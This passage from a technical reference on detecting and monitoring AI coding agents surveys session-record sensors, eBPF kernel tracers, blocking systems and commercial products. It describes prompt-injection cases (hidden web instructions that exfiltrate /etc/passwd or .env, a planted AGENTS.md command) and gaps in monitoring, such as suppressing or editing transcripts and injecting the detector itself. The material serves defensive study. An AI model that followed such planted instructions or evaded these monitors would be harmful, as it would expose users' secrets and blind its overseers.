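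*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026) shows how a system might intervene earlier, by checking each action before it runs. The system first compares the action with patterns from earlier legitimate runs, including where each argument came from, and then checks sensitive values against a list of trusted ones. A language model compares the action with the user's request only if doubt remains. On AgentDojo and a related benchmark, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed about 95% of harmless runs.

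At 10,000 sessions a day, the remaining 5% would mean about 500 interruptions, each stopping someone's work instead of adding an item to an analyst's queue. Sequeira and colleagues also designed the system for agents with a specific purpose, whose normal behaviour is more regular than a coding agent's. Detection after the fact can work with less certainty, which is a good reason to keep it alongside blocking. Hu still names real-time guardrails as the next step for all of Uber's main concerns. Uber's *ADR*, the project's code page, lists prevention as part of the system, but the open-source release doesn't include it.

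### How far to trust a session record

Session records are valuable evidence even without an automated detector. For *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed OpenClaw on a Linux machine and compared copies of the disk taken before and after each action. They found that session transcripts were the richest source of evidence. A transcript pairs each tool call with its result, and for shell commands it can include the exit code and duration. An investigator can often trace a command back to a user's message, a scheduled job or a note in the agent's memory.

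A transcript's record of a tool call is stronger evidence than the agent's explanation of it, such as a statement that it read a key "to check the connection". Li and colleagues collect the agent's reasoning because it shows how the agent interpreted the prompt. But Gruber and Hilgert point out that providers of leading models often return only summaries of that reasoning, and that even visible reasoning can omit what influenced the answer.

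The label "user" can also mislead. When OpenClaw delegates part of a task to a subagent, the main agent writes the instructions, but the subagent's transcript stores them as a user message. A detector that relies on this label would compare the subagent's actions with the main agent's instructions instead of the user's request.

The agent's software writes these files, normally under the user's account. Anthropic states that Claude Code's transcripts are unencrypted and that only the operating system's file permissions protect them. Malware running as the same user could therefore change or delete a transcript before the sensor's next hourly run. Changes on the laptop don't affect copies the sensor has already sent to Uber's servers.

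Someone can also stop Claude Code from writing a transcript. An environment variable does this, and so does the option `--no-session-persistence` when a script runs Claude Code without a person present, as the Nx malware did. An attacker who added this option today would leave ADR without a transcript to read, but the EDR record would still show the launch and its command line.

Gruber and Hilgert suggest checking for tampering in OpenClaw by looking for tool calls that appear in its log but not in the transcript, which may mean that someone edited the transcript. A security team could similarly search EDR records for shells under an agent that match no recorded tool call. Some mismatches would be harmless, such as programs started by a hook or by the user's shell settings.

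*OpenAIDR*, an independent collector built on Uber's open-source sensor, documents several gaps in the sensor that make this comparison harder. The sensor doesn't record the times of individual tool calls, although Claude Code's transcripts include them, so an analyst can't match a command to a process event to the second. It merges subagents with the session that started them. When it can't read a file, it prints an error and continues, so the missing session may go unnoticed. OpenAIDR fills these gaps for several agents. Uber's internal version of the sensor may differ from the public one.

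Even a complete transcript can miss some of what an agent's commands do. It would show that Claude Code ran `npm install` and what npm printed, but not that an install script opened a key file and sent it over the network. Process, file and network records show those actions, and session records help explain why the agent ran the command.

The detector is also exposed to hostile text, because its models read the same tickets and web pages that may have misled the agent. Li and colleagues list attempts to influence their models among the risks. In response, they pin model and prompt versions and rerun their benchmarks before any change. This guards against an update that weakens detection, but not necessarily against a new injection aimed at the detector.

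### Employees' prompts and unsupported agents

To compare an agent's actions with requests, a company has to collect its employees' prompts. Uber's sensor uses a common format that includes the user name, machine name, project folder, conversation, and the arguments and results of tool calls. Hu reports that a significant number of sessions at Uber were personal. Uber monitors these sessions but doesn't block them by default, so its security staff may have access to prompts unrelated to work.

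The collected data also includes secrets. Anthropic warns that if a tool reads a `.env` file or a command prints a credential, Claude Code writes the value to the transcript. Claude Code deletes most transcripts after 30 days by default, but Uber keeps its telemetry for 13 months. A central store with a year of conversations from thousands of developers would be an attractive target for attackers.

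Li and colleagues describe several safeguards. Automated scans remove secrets from stored telemetry where possible, only security personnel have access, and the data is encrypted in transit. Uber's legal, privacy and risk teams reviewed the system before deployment. These measures limit who can misuse the data but do little to reduce how much is collected. The paper doesn't discuss whether employees can see or challenge what the system infers about them.

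A company can collect less data, but this weakens detection. OpenAIDR's exported records leave out prompts, tool arguments and results, and keep only details such as the tool's name, its status and the time. These records can show that an agent called a file-reading tool after a Jira tool, but not that it read an SSH key or that the user had asked for a summary. A company could keep full transcripts on the laptop and retrieve one only after an alert, but someone may have deleted it by then.

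The sensor needs a separate parser for each agent it covers, and a vendor can change its file format with any update. The sensor described in the paper read three agents' records, and the deployment covered only MacBooks. Uber now says its internal system covers more than seven coding tools on macOS, Linux and Windows, but the first public version of the sensor supports only six, on macOS and Linux.

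Uber deals with the remaining agents partly by restricting them. It has blocked OpenClaw and requires a security review before employees can use a new agent. A company with looser rules would have more unmonitored agents, but it could find many of them by searching its process records for agent runtimes that never produce a session record.

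## AgentSight and Agent-Warden: following an agent's activity from the kernel

Session records omit most of what a package's install script does, because the script doesn't normally report its actions to the agent runtime. But like any other program, the script has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to start a process, open a file or make a connection. It does this with requests known as system calls. A sensor in the kernel records the install script's connections in the same way as the agent's own.

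Two research systems for Linux monitor agents from the kernel. AgentSight, from 2025, links the model's replies to what then happened on the machine. Agent-Warden, from September 2026, follows activity that leaves the agent's process tree through a file.

### eBPF

Both systems use eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel without changing the kernel's code. An eBPF program attaches to a hook, such as the start of a system call or a function in an application, and runs each time execution reaches that point. It can store data in tables called maps, which ordinary programs can read.

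Loading an eBPF program normally requires administrator rights or a specific privilege, according to the *eBPF Documentation*. The kernel's verifier then checks that the program will finish and stay within its permitted memory. It does not examine the program's purpose, so a company that installs an eBPF sensor still has to trust the sensor's supplier.

General security monitors such as Falco and Tracee already use eBPF to record system calls, but they don't capture an agent's prompts.

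### How AgentSight links a reply to an action

An agent sends its requests to the model over an encrypted connection, so a network sensor can read little beyond the destination. The encryption happens inside the agent's own process, in a library such as OpenSSL. AgentSight attaches probes to two of that library's functions, `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, and copies the text just before encryption and just after decryption. Unlike Uber's sensor, it doesn't need the agent's session files.

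A second eBPF program records process starts and the system calls that open files and connections. It builds the agent's process tree as it runs. To keep the number of events manageable, it discards those from processes outside the tree before they leave the kernel.

AgentSight then uses three kinds of evidence to link a model's reply to the events that followed:

- **Ancestry:** the process descends from the agent.
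- **Time:** the event occurred within a short window after the reply, which Zheng and colleagues set at 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments:** a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

The Gemini CLI session at the start of this reference shows how AgentSight and Agent-Warden would work. The model's reply included the command `npm install && npm test`, and the package's install script, `setup.js`, started four seconds after the installer.

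| Event | Ancestry | Time | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| bash starts with the command | match | match | match |
| npm starts | match | match | match |
| `setup.js` starts | match | no match | no match |
| `setup.js` opens a connection | match | no match | no match |

All three kinds of evidence support the link to the shell command, which the session record would contain anyway. Only ancestry supports the link to the install script. Ancestry is enough to attribute the connection to this agent, but it wouldn't show which model reply led to the connection if the model had sent several in the meantime.

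In the last step, AgentSight gives the linked events to a second language model and prompts it to act as a security analyst. The model returns an explanation and a confidence score.

### One staged attack

Zheng and colleagues tested this on a prompt injection. They told a coding agent to download and build a C project whose README pointed to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and ran a command, disguised as a necessary build step, that read `/etc/passwd` and sent it to an outside server. That file lists the machine's user accounts but normally contains no passwords on a modern Linux system.

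AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, few enough for a person to read. The trace began with the first visit to the web page and ended with the upload. The second model gave the trace a high attack score because the actions did not fit the agent's stated goal.

This shows that the method can work, but one staged attack isn't enough to estimate a detection rate. Zheng and colleagues also don't report a false-alarm rate, which would matter more in daily use because harmless sessions are so much more common. Their other two tests involved an agent stuck in a loop and a team of six agents that interfered with each other. The team produced 3,153 events even after merging, so an analyst would rely heavily on the second model's summary of a session that size. Hostile text in the session could mislead that model, as it could Uber's detector.

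### When an unrelated process continues the work

Tracing process ancestry fails when one process writes a file and an unrelated process later uses it, as happened when launchd started a tunnel program on the Mac that Elastic investigated.

AgentSight has the same difficulty on Linux. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a script and schedules it to run every hour. The system's scheduler starts the script long after the agent has exited and outside the agent's process tree, so AgentSight's filter would discard its events. Even without the filter, an hour's delay is far longer than the half-second window.

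Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, address this by marking files as well as processes. Agent-Warden marks the agent at the start and passes the mark on by four rules:

1. **Process to child.** A process that a marked process starts is also marked.
2. **Process to file.** A file becomes marked when a marked process writes to it.
3. **File to reader.** A process becomes marked when it reads a marked file.
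4. **Child to parent.** When a marked process exits, its parent becomes marked.

Each process or file is either marked or unmarked. For any event that passes influence from A to B, the update is:

mark of B afterwards = mark of B before OR mark of A

B is therefore marked if either of them was. None of the four rules removes a mark. Agent-Warden applies the rules only after an operation has succeeded, so a failed attempt to read a file does not change any marks.

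The third rule also covers many cases where one process runs a script that another process wrote, because an interpreter such as bash has to read a script before running it.

### The four rules in one example

Cui and colleagues tested Agent-Warden with a chain that crosses from one process tree to another:

```
agent                       marked from the start
└─ agent_task.sh            writes intermediate_config.tmp
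   └─ mv                    renames it to target_cpuinfo

file_monitor.sh             started independently of the agent
└─ cat                      reads target_cpuinfo
```

| Step | Event | Rule | Newly marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent starts `agent_task.sh` | process to child | `agent_task.sh` |
| 2 | The script writes a temporary file | process to file | the file |
| 3 | `cat` reads the file under its new name | file to reader | `cat` |
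| 4 | `cat` exits | child to parent | `file_monitor.sh` |

Between steps 2 and 3, `mv` renames the file. The mark survives because Agent-Warden attaches it to the inode, the kernel's record of the file, and renaming doesn't change the inode. A search for the original file name would miss the renamed file.

After step 4, the monitoring script writes to its log, and that log becomes marked too. An analyst can trace the chain from the log back to the agent, even though no agent process started the script, directly or indirectly.

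For comparison, Cui and colleagues recorded the same activity with Langfuse, a logging tool for applications built on language models. Its trace covered the agent's own steps but not the later read, because the file contained nothing that identified its origin.

Cui and colleagues ran the test 30 times with each of two versions of Agent-Warden on each of two machines, and all 120 runs reproduced the whole chain. This is good evidence that the rules work as designed. But every run used the same scripted activity with a known answer, so the test doesn't show how often Agent-Warden would miss links or add wrong ones in real agent use.

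The two versions differ in where they keep the marks. One uses a table indexed by process ID, which works on older kernels, but it has to clear old entries carefully because Linux reuses those IDs. The other attaches each mark to the kernel's own object for the process or file, so the mark disappears with the object.

File marks don't last long, though. In the tests, the independent read came tens of seconds after the agent had finished, which is well beyond AgentSight's window but much shorter than a night or a weekend. The marks are held with inodes in memory, which the kernel may drop when memory runs short and which a restart clears, so a file can stay on disk after losing its mark. This weakens the method for persistence, where a link to the agent would be especially useful. Cui and colleagues suggest storing the marks on disk, which would add work to each update.

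### Marks on harmless processes

If the rules never remove a mark, it can spread widely. Suppose an agent edits a project file and the nightly backup program reads it. The backup program becomes marked, and so does every archive and log it writes afterwards. Any program that reads one of those logs is then marked too. After a few days, the mark might cover much of the machine and be of almost no use to an analyst.

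Under the fourth rule, Agent-Warden also marks a parent process when its child exits, whether or not the parent used anything the child produced. Cui and colleagues chose this so that very short-lived processes wouldn't break the chain, and they acknowledge that it can create false links.

AgentLoupe, which Bao and colleagues published in October 2026, limits the spread by using more specific marks. Like AgentSight, it reads the agent's traffic at the encryption library, and like Agent-Warden, it passes marks through files. But each mark identifies a particular exchange with the model, and a new user prompt starts a new exchange. If an older mark influenced the new exchange, AgentLoupe links the two without merging them. It also prevents one session's marks from replacing another's, and users can set marks to expire.

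In one test of AgentLoupe, an agent session wrote a malicious instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file of project guidance that agents read. A later session read the file and ran the planted command in response to an ordinary request. AgentLoupe traced the command back to the session that wrote the instruction. A similar record could have shown which exchange with the model preceded the unexplained change to `MEMORY.md` on Elastic's Mac.

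Bao and colleagues tested only two attacks and say they haven't yet measured how often marks spread too far or fail to spread. More specific marks should reduce the problem, but there is no figure yet for how much.

### A causal link does not show intent

A mark shows that an agent's activity may have influenced a process, but not whether the user wanted the result. On Elastic's Mac, a mark on the LaunchAgent files could have connected the tunnel program to Claude Code without an analyst's help, but it still wouldn't have shown whether a developer or an intruder wanted the tunnel.

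Prompts are better evidence on this point, and Agent-Warden doesn't collect them. Cui and colleagues therefore regard AgentSight and Agent-Warden as complementary. An analyst could use file marks to find the session responsible for a delayed action, then read the captured prompts from that session.

### Linux, encryption libraries and a trusted kernel

The published tests of AgentSight and Agent-Warden all ran on Linux, but several cases in this reference were on Macs or Windows machines. eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, the project's own guide, says that AgentSight falls back on the agents' session files on macOS and Windows. On those systems, it depends on these files just as Uber's sensor does. Kernel observation is therefore more practical for Linux servers, build machines and containers than for most company laptops.

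Reading the prompts also depends on how the agent encrypts its traffic. Claude Code and Node.js contain their own copies of the encryption library, so AgentSight has to find the right functions inside each program. It can't read Cursor's prompts through eBPF and uses Cursor's session files instead. An update to an agent could break prompt capture while process records continue, so a security team should set an alert for agents that run without any captured text.

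When the two records disagree, the kernel's record of a connection is stronger evidence than the text captured by a probe on an encryption library. *Connection Escrow* (2026), which describes a system for controlling agents' network connections, points out that such a probe copies text from memory the agent controls. A fully compromised agent could interfere with that text, whereas the kernel makes its record outside the agent's memory.

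All of this assumes that the kernel has not been compromised. Cui and colleagues state that they trust the kernel, its eBPF system and the privileged program that loads Agent-Warden. An attacker who gained control of the kernel could falsify or stop the records. The assumption is reasonable for an agent that runs under an ordinary user account, but much less so if the agent has administrator rights.

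The captured data needs the same protection as Uber's session records. According to eunomia-bpf, it can also include web request headers, which often carry login tokens.

### Blocking from the same place

A hook that runs before a system call takes effect can also block the call. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on AgentSight, use such hooks in *ActPlane* to enforce rules on agents.

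An ActPlane rule can notify the agent, block an operation before it happens, or kill the process afterwards. Rules can also depend on earlier events, because ActPlane passes labels between processes, files and connections much as Agent-Warden does. One example rule stops a `git commit` unless the project's tests have passed since the code last changed. Rules the company loads before the agent starts stay in force throughout the session. The agent can add its own rules but can't weaken the company's.

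Zheng and colleagues compared ActPlane, which works below the agent's tools, with three controls that check the agent's tool calls. They used 190 coding sessions, 114 of which broke a project rule. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while the controls each detected between 34% and 40%. The controls missed almost all violations in which the forbidden action was hidden inside another program.

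In the same test, when ActPlane gave a reason and a suggested next step, the agent went on to comply after 97.7% of the violations ActPlane detected, compared with 31.4% when ActPlane gave only a refusal. This supports the idea that an EDR product should name the policy behind a block.

When it gave explanations, however, ActPlane wrongly disrupted 18 of the 76 sessions that had followed the rules, compared with one when it gave none. Overly broad rules caused 17 of the 18 disruptions, and the agents may have obeyed mistaken instructions along with correct ones.

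In a separate test on 361 workplace tasks, 106 ended unsafely without ActPlane. ActPlane prevented 78 of those outcomes, or 74%, using rules that a language model had written from the task descriptions. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a system that pauses a process that tries to send data or change files outside the project until it has checked whether the user's request covers that action. If the answer isn't clear, Argus queries a language model. If the action fails the check, Argus kills only the process responsible, and the agent can try another way.

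Text labelled "user" in a session record may have come from another agent, so Argus accepts text as the user's request only if the same text reached the agent through its command line, the terminal or another approved input channel. Instructions from a web page don't arrive through these channels, so Argus doesn't treat them as the user's request.

Across four models, Argus reduced the average success rate of staged attacks from 54.5% to 25.9%. It was least effective against attacks that resembled ordinary file reads and web requests. In 43 harmless tasks, Argus raised no false alarms when the agent ran on GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.7, but it raised 12 when the agent ran on GLM-5.2.

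A simpler approach is to restrict what a process can do after it reads a secret. *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lets a person choose which files an agent may read but not send. Once a process reads such a file, the kernel blocks network traffic for that process and any process it passes data to by a route ContractWarden covers. The system passed all 570 runs of its security tests. But the rule would also stop a legitimate test that reads a key from `.env` and sends it to the service the key belongs to. A company could start by applying the rule to files that coding tasks seldom need, such as saved browser passwords, and only record access to the rest.

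### What the monitoring costs

Each hook adds a little work to an operation, so the slowdown depends on what else the machine is doing. Because agents spend much of their time waiting for a model, the added work takes up a small share of the total time.

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, with three runs each. AgentSight added 3.4% to the running time when the agent studied a codebase, 4.9% when it wrote code and 0.4% when it compiled a project, averaging 2.9%. Bao and colleagues repeated the comparison on similar tasks and measured 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%, which also average 2.9%. The matching averages are reassuring, but the task with the most overhead differed between the two studies, so differences of a few percentage points may reflect variation in the agent's runs as much as the sensor's overhead.

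Agent-Warden's test left out the model and repeated a cycle of process starts, file reads, writes and renames 1,000 times. Agent-Warden added 0.2% to 1.1% to the time on a fast desktop processor and 3.5% on a slower ARM machine. On the desktop, the variation between runs was larger than the overhead, so the 0.2% is indistinguishable from zero.

Tests that do almost nothing except open and read files give very different results.

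| System | Activity | Added time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | three Claude Code tasks | 0.4% to 4.9% | Zheng and colleagues |
| AgentSight | three similar tasks | 1.7% to 4.5% | Bao and colleagues |
| AgentLoupe | the same three tasks | 4.5% to 8.0% | Bao and colleagues |
| Agent-Warden | bursts of process and file operations | 0.2% to 3.5% | Cui and colleagues |
| ActPlane | replayed agent session | 1.9% | Zheng and colleagues |
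| ActPlane | build of the Linux kernel | up to 8.4% | Zheng and colleagues |
| ActPlane | continuous file reads | 137% to 179% | Cui and colleagues |
| ContractWarden | continuous file reads | 36% to 62% | Cui and colleagues |

ActPlane's figures range from 1.9% to 179%, but they are compatible. With 100 rules loaded, opening a file took 13.4 microseconds instead of 0.58. A command that opened 10,000 files would therefore take about 0.13 seconds longer:

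10,000 × (13.4 − 0.58) microseconds = about 0.13 seconds

That delay is hard to notice beside a model reply that takes several seconds, but it would more than double the running time of a program that only opens files.

The file-read figures in the table come from a physical machine. On a virtual machine, where each read was slower to begin with, ContractWarden added only 12% to 13% to the read time and ActPlane added 33% to 61%. A company should therefore measure the slowdown on its own busiest machines. Build servers are the most likely to slow down noticeably, because they open many files, start many processes and rarely pause to wait for a model.

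## Agent activity the host's process records do not show

A kernel sensor can record every file an install script opens, but only on its own machine. Most analysts work from process records, which contain much less and don't show when an agent reads a file, edits a ticket or sends an email without starting a program. In October 2026, two large endpoint-security companies presented products meant to cover more of this activity. Microsoft announced that Defender could recognise 60 kinds of local agent. SentinelOne's product chief, Chris Corde, argued that traditional EDR can't monitor what happens inside agent platforms.

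### What Defender records about a local agent

Riley (2026) reported in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* that Microsoft had added 35 types of agent to its inventory, bringing the total to 60. For each agent, the inventory lists the name, version, related process, device, user and configured MCP servers. Each combination of user, device and agent type has one entry, so Claude Code running in 15 project folders appears once.

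The inventory also has an "auto-approve status" field, which could help find people who turn off approval in a settings file. A search for permission-bypass flags misses these people.

Discovery raises no alerts of its own. The hunting queries that Microsoft supplies with it show what an agent could reach. One looks for critical or sensitive assets two links from the agent's device, for example through a user who has an account on the device and access to a database. The result helps a company decide which laptops to protect first, but it doesn't depend on anything the agent has done.

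A separate function, runtime protection, examines what agents do. It uses hooks, as Uber's credential check does, and Microsoft says it inspects the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and each tool's response. In Microsoft's example, a coding agent fetches a documentation page containing hidden instructions to read the local `.env` file and post its contents to an outside address. Defender finds the instructions in the tool's response and blocks the action. In audit mode, it would raise an alert and let the agent continue. Microsoft recommends starting in that mode to check how accurate the detections are. Its overview gives no detection or false-alarm rate.

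The inspection is a quick check at each hook and doesn't monitor the agent's process continuously. Like Uber's session records, it misses what an install script does after the agent runs `npm install`. The overview mentions "dangerous actions", but the only detection it explains is for prompt injection, so it is unclear whether Defender would stop an agent that exported the whole keychain on its own initiative.

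Far fewer agents have this protection than appear in the inventory. In June it covered only Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026), a November product announcement, announced its general availability on Windows and listed OpenClaw and the ChatGPT desktop app among the supported agents. Cornelißen's *Microsoft* (2026), a German trade-press article, explains that Defender checks some agents, including OpenClaw, through their network traffic to the model instead of through hooks. This fails when an application uses HTTP/3, a newer version of the protocol used for web traffic, or certificate pinning, which means the application accepts only particular certificates and so rejects an inspecting program.

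Cornelißen notes that Microsoft used the word "introducing" for other parts of the October announcement, without giving a date or preview status.

| Function | What it is for | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Local agent discovery | lists agents, users, devices and MCP servers | documented; macOS in preview |
| Runtime protection | checks prompts, tool calls and responses | documented; preview on Windows |
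| Dynamic Agent Risk | scores how far an agent departs from what its user intended | announced |
| Dynamic Permissions | gives an agent access for one task at a time | announced |
| Guardian Agents | AI agents that check on other agents | announced |

Press accounts of the announced functions don't fully agree. Riley writes that Guardian Agents investigate after a risk score changes, while Cornelißen writes that they check other agents before every action. A company that wants to stop an action in time would need to know which description is right.

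### SentinelOne's case against traditional EDR

SentinelOne's Singularity Agentic Detection and Response is a different product from Uber's ADR, despite the shared initials. It entered early access on 21 October, according to EconoTimes' *SentinelOne Opens AI Agent Detection Product to Early Access* (2026). In an interview with Alspach (2026), *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’*, Corde said the product combines SentinelOne's endpoint sensor with technology from Prompt Security, which SentinelOne bought. The product is supposed to connect a prompt with every action that follows and detect when the agent drifts from the user's intent.

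That sales description lists no supported agents or recorded fields and gives no test results. The idea is sound, since Uber's system and AgentSight both combine prompts with actions. Ordinary EDR records an agent's child processes quite well but misses the prompt and the actions that the runtime carries out itself, so Corde's statement that "you can't actually see them with traditional EDRs" goes too far. In the LiteLLM attack, SentinelOne's own product recorded the process tree beneath Claude Code and killed it.

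Corde is also too dismissive of network gateways, which inspect traffic between an agent and its model. He says they cannot detect what an agent does to the file system, but a gateway that can decrypt the traffic could record the model's file requests and the contents returned, because both pass between the runtime and the model. It would miss a file that an install script opened and sent elsewhere. Corde also describes Claude on a laptop as a virtual machine with the model embedded in it, but the model runs on the provider's servers, which is why there is traffic for a gateway to inspect.

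### Records that can fill the gaps

Suppose a developer asks an agent to investigate a customer's complaint. The agent opens a settings file with a built-in tool, looks up the customer through an MCP server and hands part of the analysis to another agent in the cloud.

| Activity | Process record on the laptop | Where else to look | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime opens a file | nothing new | file events, agent hooks | reads, if the sensor logs only changes |
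| Agent queries a service through MCP | at most, the server's start | the service's audit log, agent hooks | whether the person or the agent made the request |
| Cloud agent runs the analysis | nothing new | cloud process records and agent logs | activity the provider doesn't expose |

### Files that the runtime reads itself

An agent's built-in file tool doesn't start a child process. A sensor that logs file reads would record `claude` opening `.env`, but many sensors don't log reads. On Linux, Elastic's rule for sensitive files receives only file-creation events. A hook can supply the path before the read happens, in time to refuse the request.

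Evidence that an agent read a file doesn't show where the contents went. The runtime normally sends a tool's output back to the model, so an outside connection normally follows any file read made through a tool. A detection that looks only for a credential read followed by an outside connection is therefore less reliable, and it should also check the destination. Traffic to the model's provider is expected, though it may still contain a secret the provider shouldn't receive, while traffic to an unfamiliar server deserves an alert.

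Changes to files are easier to record than reads. Microsoft's OpenClaw guidance includes a query for new or modified files in VS Code's extensions folder, grouped by device, account and folder. An extension can run code inside the editor's existing processes, so a file event may be the first sign of the extension. Routine updates will produce many results. The query covers only folders named `.vscode`, so it needs another path for editors such as Cursor that keep their extensions elsewhere.

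The same guidance recommends reviewing an agent's saved instructions for unexpected rules or newly trusted sources. File events can show that an instruction file changed, but someone has to read it to find out whether it now contains an attacker's instructions.

### Requests with valid tokens

A local MCP server is a child process, but the agent usually starts it once and then sends requests through the open connection. Looking up one customer and exporting ten thousand can therefore leave identical process records. If the MCP server is on the internet, the host may record only an encrypted connection from the agent.

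Defender can read many agents' lists of configured servers, including the commands that start local ones. These lists show which services an agent could use. Cornelißen notes that Microsoft's documentation does not specify whether Defender also collects credentials written into those commands, and advises developers to keep tokens out of them.

The service's own audit log is a better place to look for what happened, as it was for the public repositories created in the Nx attack. But a request made with a developer's token appears under the developer's name, and Microsoft warns that an attacker's use of valid tokens often resembles legitimate automation. Giving the agent a separate account would make its requests distinguishable from the developer's in the log. Riley reports that Microsoft is extending Entra Agent ID, part of its identity service, to give local agents their own identities.

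OAuth is a standard way to give an application access to an account without sharing the password. The online service holds the permission, so an attacker who gets a malicious application approved can keep using it after the company has wiped the laptop. Microsoft provides a query that lists applications with high privileges, their publishers and how many users have consented. It works only for companies that have turned on App Governance, the Microsoft feature that supplies the query's data.

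Intezer saw employees at several customers grant ChatGPT access to their company accounts, and saw a cluster of uploads to AI services at another customer. Most of this activity was benign. Intezer considers it "almost invisible to endpoint tooling", so the evidence has to come from sign-in records and tools that track the movement of company data.

An attacker can also take over the account behind an agent. In device-code phishing, the attacker starts a login on their own device and persuades the victim to enter the code on the genuine login page. Microsoft's November announcement describes such an attack on a developer's GitHub account, which lets the attacker misuse GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. If the attacker works from another machine, the developer's laptop has no suspicious process to record. Microsoft says Defender can respond by disabling the account and revoking its sessions,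 which suits this attack better than isolating the laptop.

### Process records from the cloud

If an agent runs on a cloud machine, its child processes run there too. Microsoft's OpenClaw guidance includes a version of its process search for containers, which package a program with the files it needs, and for Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines. The query searches the `CloudProcessEvents` table for OpenClaw's three names and returns the command line, account, container and Kubernetes namespace, a label that often identifies a team or project.

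An analyst can use this query to find an unapproved OpenClaw installation, then check where its container image came from. Unlike Microsoft's query for laptops, it doesn't look for shells or download tools. It needs a correction before use because it filters on a column called `FileName` but lists `Filenames` in the results.

The table contains only workloads that a company has connected to Defender for Cloud, Microsoft's cloud-security service. A company can connect containers it runs itself. On a managed platform, the provider controls the machine, and the customer depends on the records the provider makes available.

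Google Cloud offers such a record for agents on its platform. It issues an "Unexpected Child Shell" finding when a process unexpectedly starts a shell. The finding lists the parent process, the shell, the shell's arguments and environment variables, and the affected agent. The environment variables, which have no separate column in Defender's process table, can show how someone configured the command. They can also contain keys, so the company running the agents should restrict who can open the finding.

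Google treats the finding as a possible sign of an attack and tells analysts to look for related findings from around the same time, then check the agent's settings and logs. Its page for the finding doesn't explain how the detector classifies a shell as unexpected. For a cloud agent that answers customers' questions, a shell is probably a stronger signal than on a developer's laptop, because the agent has little reason to start one. For a cloud agent that writes and runs code, a shell would be as normal as one started by Claude Code.

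A hijacked cloud agent can do damage through a database or email service without starting a shell, in which case its tool calls matter more than its processes. In its November announcement, Microsoft added agents on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Gemini and Vertex AI, and Anthropic's Claude to Defender's inventory, but for these agents it offers only posture assessment, a preview feature that reviews their configuration and risks. Such a review can show that an agent has excessive permissions, but not whether the agent has used them.

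### What a virtual machine hides from its host

Intezer and Microsoft recommend isolating agents. A virtual machine (VM) behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system, so an agent inside it can't open the developer's SSH keys unless someone shares them with the VM. The agent's activity is also easier to identify because nobody uses the VM for anything else.

The cost is visibility from outside. The agent's shells are processes of the VM's operating system, and the host, the physical machine underneath, doesn't list them as its own. A download might look like this:

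```
Host
└─ virtual machine program         one long-running process

Virtual machine
└─ node …/openclaw/index.js        OpenClaw
   └─ bash                         shell for the tool call
      └─ curl                      download
```

A sensor on the host can record the VM program's network traffic and its changes to shared folders. To record processes inside the VM, such as a shell or curl, a company needs another sensor there. Unlike VMs, containers share a kernel with the machine that runs them, so a kernel sensor on a Linux server can record their processes. On Macs and Windows laptops, Linux containers normally run inside a VM, so the host's sensor records little of their activity.

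To cover this gap, Microsoft recommends that companies enrol agents' machines in Defender and apply stricter policies to them, as well as using a dedicated VM. Companies then have to license and maintain another sensor for each VM. If developers create and delete VMs several times a day, that sensor also has to start when the VM does.

Microsoft's newer sandbox, Execution Container, keeps the monitoring outside the container. Riley reports that a compromised agent therefore can't switch it off. This is an advantage over a sensor that shares a machine with the agent, provided that the agent can't escape from the sandbox and the outside monitor sees enough detail. Even a record safe from tampering would be of little use if it showed only one container making encrypted connections.

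Microsoft recommends rebuilding an OpenClaw machine regularly, and immediately after anything abnormal. Rebuilding removes hidden changes, but it also deletes any session transcripts and malicious files that investigators haven't copied. The sensor should send its records off the machine as it collects them, and the analyst should save the disk before deleting the machine.

Restoring a backup could also bring back instructions that an attacker planted in the agent's memory, even if the backup contains no credentials. According to Microsoft, copying OpenClaw's `workspace` folder preserves its working state without credentials, while copying the whole `.openclaw` folder includes tokens. Backing up only `workspace` therefore avoids restoring a stolen token, but not the planted instructions.

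Isolation also does not protect remote services that the agent can access. An agent that cannot escape its VM can still delete a company's repositories if it can reach GitHub and has a token that allows deletion. Microsoft therefore recommends limiting OpenClaw's permissions and giving it only non-sensitive data.

### Prevention when detection fails

These gaps strengthen the argument for restricting agents in advance. Microsoft argues that an agent that can browse outside content and install extensions will eventually process something malicious, so companies should prioritize containment and recovery rather than rely on preventing the initial compromise. If the agent can't reach a password, it doesn't matter whether the sensor would have recorded the theft. The argument also applies to agents that nobody has hijacked. Riley reports that Hayete Gallot, who runs Microsoft's security business,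 thinks some models will reach a goal in ways nobody intended.

Most of the GitHub tokens stolen in the Nx attack still worked more than a day later, and attackers used them to make private code public. Tokens that expired after an hour would have prevented most of the later damage, even at companies that never noticed the theft, but they would not have stopped the first upload, which the script made straight away.

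However, some of the controls Microsoft announced in October depend on detection. Under Dynamic Conditional Access, an agent loses permissions as its risk score rises. If the attack leaves no signal that raises the score, the agent keeps its permissions. The first restriction Riley describes makes the agent read-only, which would prevent it from deleting a database but not from stealing the data, unless something else limits where it can send data.

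Dynamic Permissions would depend less on detection because an agent would receive only the permissions its current task needs. Microsoft also promises that an agent will never have more authority than the person it works for. That limit would have made little difference in the cases on developers' machines, because the malicious processes needed only the developer's own rights, which they already had.

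It is hard to decide what a task needs. When a request is vague, such as fixing a build, the needs often become clear only after work has started. In the study by Davidovich and colleagues, company-style restrictions caused coding agents to complete fewer tasks. The conflict between safety and usefulness is greater for a personal assistant. People install OpenClaw to handle their email and files, but Microsoft's safest configuration keeps it away from personal and work accounts. That makes the assistant much safer, but many users would see little point in having it.

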